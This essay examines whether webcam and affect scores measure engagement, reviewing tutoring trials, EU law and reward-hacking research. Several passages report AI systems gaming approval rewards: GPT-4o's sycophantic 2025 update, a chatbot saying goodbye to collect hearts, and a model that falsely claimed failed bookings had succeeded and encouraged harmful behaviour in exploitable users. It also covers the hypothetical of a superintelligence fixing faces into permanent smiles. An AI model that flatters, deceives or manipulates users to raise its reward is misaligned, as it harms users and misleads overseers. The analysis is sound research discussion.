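Suppose a developer wants the webcam score from the online lecture to measure how absorbed a student was in the last five minutes. The plan below starts with the tests that take the least work, because if the score clearly fails those, the developer can skip the more demanding ones.

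1. Write down the interpretation, the students it covers and the decision it will support, along with the results that would refute it. A lecturer who wants to know when to slow down needs an accurate class average, while one who wants to know whom to help needs accurate scores for individuals.

2. Change one cue at a time with about twenty volunteers. Have them follow a lecture with their heads down, taking notes, and then face the same lecture while listening to an unrelated podcast through headphones. The score should be higher for the note-taking. If it is higher for the podcast, the software is mainly measuring head position. Then run the same recordings with different backgrounds and lighting, which should leave the scores alone.

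3. Collect new data from about 200 students in real lectures. Ask them at random moments how absorbed they have been and how happy they feel, and promise that their teachers will not see the answers. Have observers rate some of the same moments separately. Repeat a few questions to estimate the reliability of the answers.

4. Compare the software with simple rivals on these students. One rival always predicts the average answer, and another uses only head position. If head position predicts the students' answers equally well, the rest of the system adds nothing.

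5. Check that the score correlates more strongly with reported absorption than with reported happiness. Do this between students and also within each student over time, since the software could succeed at one and fail at the other.

6. Compare students who report equal absorption but differ in skin colour, sex, disability or whether they wear glasses, and correct for noise in their answers. A random sample of 200 may be too small for this. If only 20 of the students wear glasses, the margin of error on their average score is nearly half a standard deviation, so the developer should recruit more people from the smaller groups.

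7. Publish the results for the exact version tested, including the failures, and repeat the relevant steps after any retraining or move to a new setting. Success with students alone at their laptops would be little evidence about a classroom, where looking away from the screen may mean listening to a classmate.

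## What follows when affect scores are acted on

The pragmatic defence of affect scores is that they can improve decisions without measuring the construct they are named for. If a tutoring program repeats an explanation whenever its software detects boredom, and students learn more as a result, a school has a good reason to use the program even if the score mostly tracks head position.

The defence depends on results, so it needs a controlled trial. A good trial includes a group that gets the same responses as the students whose tutor reacts to boredom, but at random times. Without that group, any benefit might come from the extra help or kinder messages rather than from detecting boredom. If the same help works equally well at random times, the school doesn't need the camera.

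### Trials of tutors that respond to affect

*I Feel Your Pain*, by D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues, describes several early trials. In one, researchers randomly assigned 84 learners to one of two versions of AutoTutor, a program that teaches through conversation. The affective version monitored the learner's answers, body movements and face for signs of boredom, confusion and frustration, and responded with encouragement, a suitable facial expression and an emotional tone of voice. Over two 30-minute sessions, it helped learners who knew little about the subject, but only in the second session. In the first, it was less effective for learners who already knew a lot. No group received encouragement at random, so the encouragement may have worked regardless of what the program detected.

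GazeTutor had an easier measurement problem. When an eye tracker suggested that learners had stopped paying attention, the tutor told them where to look and repeated what they had apparently missed. Each of 48 learners studied biology both with and without this feature. They did better on deep-reasoning questions with it, although they reported no more motivation or engagement. Of these trials, this one best supports the pragmatic defence, since a tutor can respond to whether someone looked at the diagram without measuring how engaged they feel. But repeating material also gave them more teaching, which could explain the gain. Learners with low scholastic aptitude did somewhat worse with the feature than without it.

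A trial of UNC-ITSPOKE, a physics tutor that students talk to, included a random control. When a student's answer was correct but sounded uncertain, the tutor added an explanation. A second group got the same kind of explanation after randomly chosen answers, and a third got none. Among the 72 students, those with the adaptive tutor learned slightly more than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. D'Mello and colleagues attribute this largely to errors in detecting uncertainty, which gave the tutor fewer chances to respond. They may be right, but that would mean the tutor needs better measurement, contrary to the pragmatic defence.

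*Evaluating a Spoken Dialogue System* (Litman and Forbes-Riley, 2014) tested a later version with 67 college students in three groups. Students made 51% of the possible improvement when the tutor responded to signs of disengagement, 53% when it responded to both disengagement and uncertainty, and 47% when it ignored both. These differences were not significant. With groups this small, responding to both states could be anywhere from about 7 percentage points worse to about 20 points better than ignoring both. Confirming a gain of the observed size would take nearly 200 students per group.

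The effect of the adaptive tutors differed significantly between men and women. The table gives average learning gains, with the number of students in brackets.

| Tutor | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores both states | 38.7% (11) | 54.6% (11) |
| Responds to disengagement | 62.2% (10) | 40.6% (12) |
| Responds to both | 58.8% (7) | 47.5% (16) |

Men learned significantly more when the tutor responded to disengagement, while the differences among women could easily be due to chance. In an earlier experiment by the same team, a hidden person detected students' uncertainty, and responding to it helped only women. The two experiments tested different responses, so they don't strictly conflict, but a sex difference that changes direction between small studies is a poor basis for choosing a tutor.

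Studies of newer tutoring systems have not settled whether responding to students' emotions helps them. Students who tried the maths tutor *MathBuddy* (2025) with emotion detection on and off were generally more satisfied with it on. But the system detected no negative emotion in their messages in either condition, so timely responses to written frustration can't explain the higher satisfaction. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that after a student showed confusion, replies that acknowledged the difficulty or offered encouragement had no detectable association with better understanding in the student's next message. The study was observational and looked only one message ahead, so encouragement might still help students persist.

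The trials give the pragmatic defence some support, mostly from subgroups and from a system that only had to detect where people were looking. None of them tested a dashboard that shows a teacher how engaged a class is.

### When people learn what raises the score

The students in these trials had little reason to influence the detectors, but students do have a reason once a score has consequences. If a university counted webcam engagement towards a participation mark, for example, students would soon discover that facing the screen raises their mark.

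In the earlier worked example, raters' labels depended partly on felt engagement and more on a habit of looking attentive. When a model is trained on such labels, a student can raise their score by becoming absorbed in the lecture, or by watching the camera and nodding. The second is easier and affects the score more, so it will probably account for most of the increase.

The average score would then rise without any rise in engagement. The score would also become worse at distinguishing between students, because it would increasingly reflect who makes the effort to look engaged. Real engagement could even fall, for instance if a student stops taking notes because she loses marks for looking down. A lecturer whose evaluation depends on the class average could similarly raise it, for instance by replacing a difficult derivation with a funny story.

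A validation study done before the score had consequences cannot rule out that students now perform for it, because its participants had no reason to. To check, a school would have to compare the scores with confidential self-reports again after a term or two of use. It could also reduce the incentive to perform by showing the score only to the student.

Sometimes people want to improve the outward display itself. *An Interpretable Closed-Loop Intelligent Tutoring System for Multimodal Affective Feedback* (2026) describes a tutor for adults practising presentations, who spent 30 days reviewing its feedback and refining their delivery. A speaker who learns to look enthusiastic has arguably learned part of the skill. But the study measured improvement with scores from its own automated pipeline. Higher scores could mean that people became better speakers or that they learned to do what the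 software scores highly. Ratings from a human audience would help distinguish the two.

### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiley faces

A machine rewarded for a high affect score can exploit the same gap, and a powerful machine would have far more ways to do so than a student with a webcam. This problem entered AI safety through a dispute over a proposal for making superintelligent machines safe.

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed making such machines love all humans. Engineers would first train simpler machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines had learned into more complex ones as a permanent source of reward, so that human happiness would reinforce a machine's behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it. Hibbard saw some of the dangers, and warned against simply maximising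 average happiness because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about and researches the risks of advanced AI, objected on a mailing list in 2003 that huge numbers of tiny mannequins would also trigger such a recogniser. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked whether a superintelligence with this reward would cover the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces.

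Hibbard (2006) had already answered a draft of the chapter by email, arguing that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which tiny pictures would not fool. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that the scenario contradicts itself, because the machine is clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. He also complained that Yudkowsky was attacking an outdated proposal. In 2004, Hibbard had suggested that the machine should keep updating how it recognises happiness, with people's agreement as the reward.

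In the blog post *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replied that examples do not determine what counts as a smile. Suppose the training photographs show smiling people, frowning people, cats and boats. A rule that accepts only smiling people fits these examples, but so does a rule that also accepts molecular smiley faces, because no such faces appeared in training. A machine could therefore distinguish a smiley face from a smiling person and still count both as smiles.

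Yudkowsky argued that the problem would remain even if the recogniser agreed with Hibbard about every human smile. A weak machine could produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work, but a powerful enough one could fix people's faces in a permanent smile. Under the 2004 version, such a machine could mass-produce things that express agreement.

Hibbard's objection to the smiley faces has some force, since a good recogniser can easily tell a drawing from a person. But accuracy doesn't help with the permanent smiles, because the recogniser classifies those faces correctly. The smiles no longer depend on how people feel, as a student's nodding can stop depending on whether she is listening. Filling the galaxy would take a machine far beyond any that exists, but a sign can stop depending on the feeling behind it without one.

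### Rewarding users' approval

Chatbot developers have faced a milder form of this problem when using thumbs-up ratings as a proxy for whether an answer was good for the user. Users give these ratings deliberately, whereas software infers emotions.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had started to flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). It presented this as an early assessment and did not estimate how much the ratings alone had contributed.

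Before the update's release, automated tests went well overall, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response. That response included thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that had been used as a reward. By Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, agreement between two measures that share a method is weak evidence. The testers, whose impressions were more independent of the reward, turned out to be right.

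Meta measured a similar trade-off. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a user would give a chatbot's message a heart. The model's predictive validity was initially high. Across ten versions of the chatbot not directly optimised for hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often users gave them.

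The team then used the predictor as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions of the chatbot on users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users give hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so the 28% increase means about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. At the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye for no reason. Users often give a heart as a conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one in the training data. The correlation of 0.95 did not reveal this problem because it came from chatbots that had not been trained to raise the predictor's scores.

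Rewards of this kind can also produce worse behaviour than flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. Users of a booking assistant tended to give bad ratings when it admitted an error, so the model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward it for doing so, even when they made up only 2% of users, and to behave normally with the rest. Real users may be harder to exploit than simulated ones, so the experiment is better evidence that this training can cause such behaviour than of how often it does.

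Approval may not be the main source of sycophancy, though. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three measures of sycophancy to test three open language models after each stage of training. Before training on preferences between answers, the models' sycophancy scores were at least 92% as high as they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

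The human choices behind such training also favour agreement only weakly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) analysed three collections of these choices. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and often in cases where agreement was appropriate. But the margin depended heavily on the setting. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, it was 23.4 points among voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and −2.3 points in a collection designed to capture diverse values across five countries.

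A weak average preference for sycophantic answers can still have a large effect, because training pushes a model towards the answers with the highest rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are over-represented among those answers. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested models trained on thumbs-up ratings or hearts, so their results are compatible with those of OpenAI and Meta. Their results do suggest that removing such a reward would leave much of the sycophancy in place.

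### The inference from body to emotion in EU law

The European Union restricts some uses of emotion recognition whether or not they produce good results. *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), a guide from the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers only AI that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as faces and voices.

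Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include this ban, according to Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025). The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and remains in force in late 2026. Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

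In the Act's recitals, which set out the reasons for its rules, legislators express serious concerns about the scientific basis of these systems. They note that emotional expression varies across cultures and situations, and even within one person. They list limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability as key shortcomings, which correspond closely to failures to meet three of the requirements in Barrett and colleagues' review of faces. They also cite the imbalance of power at work and in education, so a more accurate system would not remove every reason for the ban.

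According to the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a school may not use emotion recognition to infer its students' interest or attention, which rules out the typical engagement camera. The workplace ban also covers recruitment and probation. The guidelines treat how someone types as biometric data, but not what they write. The medical exception does not cover general stress monitoring by an employer.

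A tutoring company therefore may not infer frustration from a pupil's voice in an EU school, but the ban does not cover inferring it from the wording of her answers. The ban depends on the type of data, not on which score is more valid. The pragmatic defence doesn't help the company, because better exam results are neither a medical nor a safety reason.

Many other uses remain legal, such as a call centre's analysis of its customers' voices. The Act classes emotion recognition outside the banned settings as high-risk, but the resulting duties do not yet apply. Software that detects a smile or a frown does not count as emotion recognition unless someone uses the result to infer an emotion. The Act separates modest interpretations of a score from ambitious ones, much as Messick did.

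### What vendors claim for their scores

Microsoft withdrew emotion inference from its face-analysis service before the EU adopted its ban. In June 2022, it closed the feature to new customers and gave existing ones a year to stop using it. The company cited the lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are, the difficulty of generalising across uses, regions and demographic groups, and concerns about privacy. It kept the technology for some accessibility tools, such as an app that describes their surroundings to blind people.

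Amazon's Rekognition service returns labels such as "happy" and "sad" for faces in images, each with a confidence score. Amazon says in its developer documentation that these labels describe only a face's physical appearance and are "not a determination of the person's internal emotional state". Amazon adds that someone pretending to look sad may not be sad. A manager who used the labels to find unhappy employees would be ignoring Amazon's instructions and, in the EU, probably breaking the law.
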